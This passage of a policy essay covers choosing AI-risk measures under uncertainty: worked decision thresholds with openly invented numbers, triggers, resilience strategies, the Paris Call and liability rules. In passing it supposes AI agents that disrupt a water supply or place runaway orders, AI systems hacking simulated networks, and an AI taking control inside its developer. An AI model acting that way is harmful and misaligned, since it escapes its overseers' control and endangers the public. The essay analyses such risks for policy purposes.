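These response times are measured from different kinds of event, so only large differences between them are informative. Schools had also made other rules about AI in the meantime. The fastest responses came when there was an obvious emergency and one organisation could act without waiting for anyone else. It is clear whether a leaked flaw has been fixed, but nobody could point to a day on which AI began to harm students' learning.

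Fast responses also may not last. A letter, a website shutdown, a submission limit and a school ban each needed only a few people to decide, and none of them fixes the original problem. The PHP fixes permanently solved the problem for those who installed them, but the foundation still has only one full-time employee. More lasting measures are just beginning. Britain's government is building Cyber Shield and plans to pass a law on cyber resilience, and Japan and South Korea are tightening rules they already changed after earlier breaches. Cybersecurity experts told The Straits Times that the existing laws weren't enough, especially against attackers abroad.

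### What this means for the four positions

AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, a test that a model solved in as little as five hours. AISI studies AI full time, yet AI progress outpaced its forecasts all year. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's advice to settle difficult decisions in advance. Schools and the job market, where change has been slower, give them less support, since nothing there yet resembles a century of change in a decade.

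Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the attacks themselves best. Criminals mostly used old weaknesses, ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of the attacks the NCSC saw, and the effect on jobs has been limited. But their strategy relies on ordinary institutions doing routine work, and an example from the same year shows how badly that can go. A programming language used by most of the world's websites had a known weakness for two years because too few people had time to repair it.

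The PHP case is also the clearest evidence for using the time before a danger spreads, as Toner recommends. The developers had 81 days to prepare fixes, which were ready, or nearly so, when the secret got out. That time didn't help owners of old versions much, because they needed years of maintenance that nobody had done. More warning would have helped them only if somebody had been responsible for acting on it.

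People who want to slow or restrict AI can argue that defenders had a head start only because Anthropic and OpenAI held models back. The delay may also have improved the model, since SecurityWeek reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts in OpenAI's tests to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But restricting the newest models would have done little about the autumn's attacks, because the attackers were using cheap open models and resold accounts. AISI's own test is the better argument for slowing down, because specialists looking for dangerous behaviour didn't keep their agents away from real people.

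## How to choose measures before the evidence is settled

By December 2026, specialists still disagreed about how fast AI was improving, whether Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold, and whether AI was reducing jobs for young people. Governments have to decide what to do despite such disagreement, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI's abilities grow quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they don't say how to weigh one mistake against the other.

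### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose preparing for a fast transition to much more capable AI costs 10, and going through one unprepared costs 100. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If the probability of a fast transition is p, doing nothing costs 100p on average. Preparation that prevents the whole loss costs 10 whether or not the transition is fast, so preparing is cheaper on average if p is above 10%.

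If preparation prevents only half the loss, its average cost is 10 + 50p. That is less than 100p only if p is above 20%. In general:

threshold = cost of preparing ÷ (loss × share of the loss prevented)

| Share of the loss prevented | Preparation pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | never pays |

People can agree on a decision without agreeing on p, the probability of the loss. Suppose the loss would be 100 and a measure that costs 10 would prevent half of it. The measure is worth buying if p is above 20%, so someone who puts p at 25% and someone who puts it at 90% should both buy it. If it cost 20, the threshold would be 40% and they would disagree. Someone who puts p at 5% should refuse it at either price, but should accept it at a price of 2.

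The same formula applies when a society might prepare for the wrong threat. A defence that works perfectly, but only against one of five equally likely threats, prevents 20% of the loss on average. It is worth funding only if a fast transition is more likely than not, so a narrow defence has to be cheap or aimed at a threat identified with some confidence.

### Permanent losses, side effects and waiting

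The example assumes the loss happens once. If society couldn't undo the harm and suffered it every year for ten years, the loss would be 1,000, and complete protection would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%. This is why people who fear an AI takeover want to act on evidence that others consider weak.

Preparations can also be hard to undo. If a restriction costs 10 a year and nobody repeals it for five years, it costs 50 in total, and the threshold for complete protection rises from 10% to 50%. Side effects raise the threshold too. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, for example, often block legitimate biologists. If a measure that costs 10 also does 5 worth of harm, the thresholds of 10% and 20% become 15% and 30%.

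A government can also wait and learn. Suppose p is 20%, and the government prepares only once it sees that a fast transition is coming. It then pays 10 for complete protection, unless it acts too late and suffers the full loss of 100. If the chance of being too late is q, waiting costs on average:

0.2 × (100q + 10(1 − q)) = 2 + 18q

Preparing now costs 10, so waiting is cheaper if q is below about 44%. Waiting costs 3.8 if q is 10% and 12.8 if q is 60%. An organisation that can repair its software in a day can therefore wait much longer for good evidence than a hospital that needs years to replace its computers.

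### Measures worth taking either way

A no-regret measure is worth taking whether AI progress turns out fast or slow. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, suggest starting a national strategy with several such measures. Maintaining widely used software is a good example. Repairing PHP's old flaws earlier would have protected websites from anyone who found and exploited those flaws, with or without AI.

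In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a similar case for biosecurity, because defences against an engineered disease also help against natural ones. He adds that many of the steps the United States took after the attacks of 11 September 2001 proved useful against threats unrelated to terrorism.

These measures usually fail because nobody carries them out. Most were worthwhile before anyone worried about AI, and governments and companies neglected them then as well. People also stretch the term to cover measures that seem sensible but that they could later regret. For example, Jackson points out that it costs real money to maintain a manual backup for a power grid that AI normally runs. If AI turned out to be very reliable, the operator might well regret paying for it.

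### Keeping a way back

That backup is better described as a measure that keeps options open. Jackson recommends several others. Owners of data centres could develop ways to switch off one customer's misbehaving AI system without shutting down the whole building. People who let an AI agent manage their money could keep some of it in an account the agent can't reach.

Such measures make waiting safer. In the invented example, suppose a government spends 2 now on plans, equipment and training, which cuts its chance of acting too late from 60% to 10%. Its average cost falls from 12.8 to 5.8, less than the 10 it would cost to prepare fully now.

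An option that exists on paper can still be useless in an emergency. Engineers who haven't run a grid by hand for ten years may no longer know how, and officials may lack the authority to act. Firefighters clearly have the authority to cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson expects a much more complicated argument over cutting it to a data centre where somebody's AI agent is disrupting the local water supply. Unless responders and companies have prepared together, they may not be able to work out in time which system to turn off. Players in one of RAND's crisis games wanted a detailed response plan before a crisis began.

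### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger, such as the one MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest for automated AI research, lets a government put off an expensive measure without having to argue for it from scratch later.

For example, a health ministry could have decided in early 2026 that hospitals must isolate their most important equipment within 90 days of an AI model taking over one of AISI's simulated company networks. If the ministry had chosen the small test network, Mythos Preview would have set off the trigger in April, and hospitals would have finished in July, before the autumn's attacks. If it had chosen Zero Energy, the hardest network, the trigger would have come on 1 December and the deadline on 1 March. By then, if downloadable models lag behind the best models by as much as the NCSC usually estimates, anyone might be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra.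 But if the attacks had never come, the earlier trigger would have cost more.

Many triggers are harder to observe than a break-in, as Anthropic and METR found with the doubling in the pace of AI research. People can also ignore a trigger, and if the response is expensive, those who have to pay for it will look for reasons why the event doesn't count. One remedy is to let an outside body decide whether the trigger has been met, and to start the response automatically unless somebody with authority publicly cancels it. Company promises rarely work this way. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such efforts remain voluntary.

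A vague trigger is most dangerous when the response can't be undone. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly interfering with training at first, and in the extreme by attacking data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from seeking such a lead.

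In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that no obvious threshold would tell a government when to attack. Each side would watch the other's progress with near paranoia and might start a war over a misreading. He also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. His objection depends partly on expecting superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps. But even a sudden leap would be hard to recognise from outside, since METR needed 11 weeks with Anthropic's own data to estimate how fast one company was progressing. A false alarm under this proposal could start a war, whereas one that makes hospitals isolate their equipment too early wastes money.

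### Testing a plan against several futures

The fourth method is to compare plans across many possible futures without deciding how likely each one is. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* tests American strategy against eight worlds, which come from different answers to three questions, including whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence.

A smaller example with invented costs shows how the comparison works. A specific defence costs 10 and stops the expected threat completely but does nothing against any other threat. General resilience also costs 10 and halves the loss from any threat, which would otherwise be 100. A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that future.

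| Plan | Slow progress | Fast, expected threat | Fast, unexpected threat | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Specific defence | 10 | 10 | 110 | 50 |
| General resilience | 10 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 70 | 20 |

Paying for both is never the cheapest plan, but it always comes close, so a planner who can't say which future is likely has good reason to pay for both. But this method gives an unlikely future as much weight as a likely one. If slow progress were 95% certain, doing nothing would cost 5 on average, while paying for both would cost more than 20.

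The result also depends on which futures planners consider. Chorev and Predd (2025) recall in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American officials could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but failed to plan for the most difficult forms those trends might take. This is a fair argument for including unpleasant scenarios, but it can't show how often such planning helps, because all three examples are crises that happened and few people remember plans for crises that never happened.

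Scenarios can also share a hidden assumption. Jackson uses four futures that range from rare, minor AI accidents to damage far greater than AI's benefits. He assumes large benefits in all four and mostly leaves out who receives them, as he acknowledges. A plan could do well in all four and still fail in a country where a few investors get the benefits and the accidents harm everyone else.

### Three strategies from RAND

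In 2026 RAND published three different arguments for making resilience central to national strategy. In the broadest, its grand strategy paper, RAND applies ideas from engineering, psychology and ecology to the economy, to individuals and communities, and to national security. This breadth suits a technology with unpredictable effects. But a goal this broad isn't enough for an official with a fixed budget to decide which kind of resilience to fund first.

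Jackson argues that resilience can help a country get ahead. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complicated system with tightly connected parts, small failures combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone understands them. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems of this kind. In a survey of firms that already use AI, only one in five said they had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents. Jackson therefore expects frequent accidents that fall well short of catastrophe, and thinks a country should judge its AI strategy by the benefits that remain after subtracting the damage these accidents cause.

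He compares the race to develop advanced AI to a sprint, and the years of using it to a marathon. A country that loses the sprint can still win the marathon if accidents cost it less. In his illustration, the runner-up's costs are only 5% lower than the winner's. He gives no other figures, so I have invented some to show what the argument depends on. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the runner-up starts four years late.

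| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net gain | Runner-up's yearly net gain | Time the runner-up needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | less than 2 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 80 years |
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 720 years |

A small advantage in resilience therefore decides the race only if accidents cancel out nearly all of AI's benefits. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when accidents do little harm, and those he describes have so far done fairly little. His argument is more persuasive for countries that aren't racing to develop AI. They have no development costs to recover, they can learn from others' mistakes, and accidents elsewhere may affect them whether or not they use much AI themselves.

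His practical advice doesn't depend on the race. A company can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, record which agent did what, and keep a way to stop each one. With these precautions, an agent that tries to order a part thousands of times instead of once causes a nuisance rather than chaos in the supply chain. They work even if no one knows whether the cause was a criminal, a foreign government or a faulty agent.

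The third strategy is about war between great powers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that a state may take terrible risks to build AGI first, or to stop a rival from doing so, if it believes the first country to build AGI will dominate all others. Their strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive a period of rapid change without having to strike first. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

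Mazarr suggests something similar, plus a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants better intelligence about rivals' progress and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind. Some of his measures would make other strategies harder. For example, hiding and scattering data centres protects them from attack but would make it harder for inspectors to verify an agreement to slow AI development.

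Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is the most useful of the three if the main danger is a frightened government, and Jackson's is the most useful if the main danger is a long series of accidents. Neither would do much about an AI system that took control inside the company that built it. Jackson sets such extreme cases aside and says that resilience should add to prevention rather than replace it.

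### What governments have promised

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France held a video meeting with about 50 political leaders, researchers and company heads. Some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, share information about serious incidents, and give whistleblowers confidential channels.

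Accounts differ on who signed the declaration. The Dutch government lists nine governments, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names only Canada and five others. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the talks but doesn't list them as signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary joined the call.

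The most demanding promise in the Paris Call is that developers will be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, which covers the unreleased models that outsiders find hardest to study. Other promises are much looser. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and on incidents the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". These promises set no deadlines, budgets or penalties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the agreement lacks teeth.

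Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" within a year, with independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. A year is fast for diplomacy, but longer than open-weight models usually take to catch up. So far, states have not committed to meeting his request.

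Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's declaration urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country access to a basic amount of computing power. If someone paid for the chips, many poorer countries could test the models they use instead of relying on the developers' word.

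In the United States, the agreement that technology leaders signed with President Trump in September relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified tests of AI models and for "trusted partners", but the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the criticism that there are no criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner.

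These promises become useful once somebody has the staff, money and authority to carry them out. Britain already has some of these in AISI and the NCSC. The countries that signed in Paris could show similar progress by naming the office that will receive incident reports and how many people will work there.

### Where the four positions agree

Some measures make sense under all four views of how to prepare, although supporters of each view give different reasons for them and may not consider them the top priority. Others make sense only if one view is largely right.

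| Measure | Who has reason to support it | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts in government | All four | Little |
| Incident reports and outside testing | All four | How much the law should require |
| Faster software repairs and DNA screening | All four | Whether they are enough |
| Short delays that give defenders a head start | All four, with reservations | Whether governments may impose them |
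| Early rules for space and AI rights | Mainly MacAskill and Moorhouse | Whether anyone can write good ones yet |
| Open-weight releases as a form of resilience | Mainly Narayanan and Kapoor | What happens if a release proves dangerous |
| Long-term limits on who can have advanced AI | Only supporters of restriction | Whether anyone could enforce them |
| Sabotage of a rival's AI project | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Whether it would cause a war |

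The measures at the top are mostly cheap and easy to reverse, so their thresholds are low. Those at the bottom could do great harm if their supporters were wrong about the future, and some would be almost impossible to reverse.

Agreement on goals may not lead to agreement on measures. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, identify two conditions for benefiting from AI: people must keep meaningful control over their lives, and rival powers must remain reasonably stable. People from all four camps could accept both conditions and still disagree about whether to stop the next training run.

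### Powers that outlast an emergency

A government that faces a sudden danger may take powers it would never get in normal times and not give them back. In November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Tehran, President Carter declared a national emergency with respect to Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents renewed the emergency for more than four decades. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so an expiry date is a weak protection if the person who holds the power can also extend it.

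Emergency powers over AI could be even harder to give up, because the danger may never clearly end. Each new generation of models would give the government another reason to keep them. A law could end the powers after, say, six months unless the legislature votes to renew them, and require the government to publish what it has used them for. Legislators might let a useful power lapse at a bad moment, but they could restore it with another vote, whereas citizens could not vote out a government that used its control of the best AI to stay in office.

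### Who pays

The people who can prevent an accident most cheaply often bear only a small part of its cost. Suppose a company's AI agent has a 20% chance of causing damage of 100, of which the company would bear 5. A precaution that costs 10 would prevent the damage. It would save society 20 on average but the company only 1, so the company won't buy it. If the law made the company liable for 60 of the damage, the precaution would save it 12 on average, and the company would buy it.

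Jackson describes how this problem spreads through connected businesses. A careful firm may decide that precautions are pointless because an accident at a careless supplier would harm it anyway. After 2001, researchers studying similar risks from terrorism suggested that businesses work together, and Jackson adds that regional or national governments could take the lead.

Insurance could help, because an insurer can charge careless firms more. But insurers have little experience of AI accidents, and a similar lack of experience with terrorism made many people fear that insurers would stop covering it after the September 11 attacks. The largest accidents could also cost more than private insurers can pay. Taxpayers would then probably cover the rest, as they do after other disasters. If companies expect this, they have less reason to be careful. A government that promises to cover the largest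 losses should therefore first require the firms it protects to limit what their AI agents can do and to report what goes wrong.
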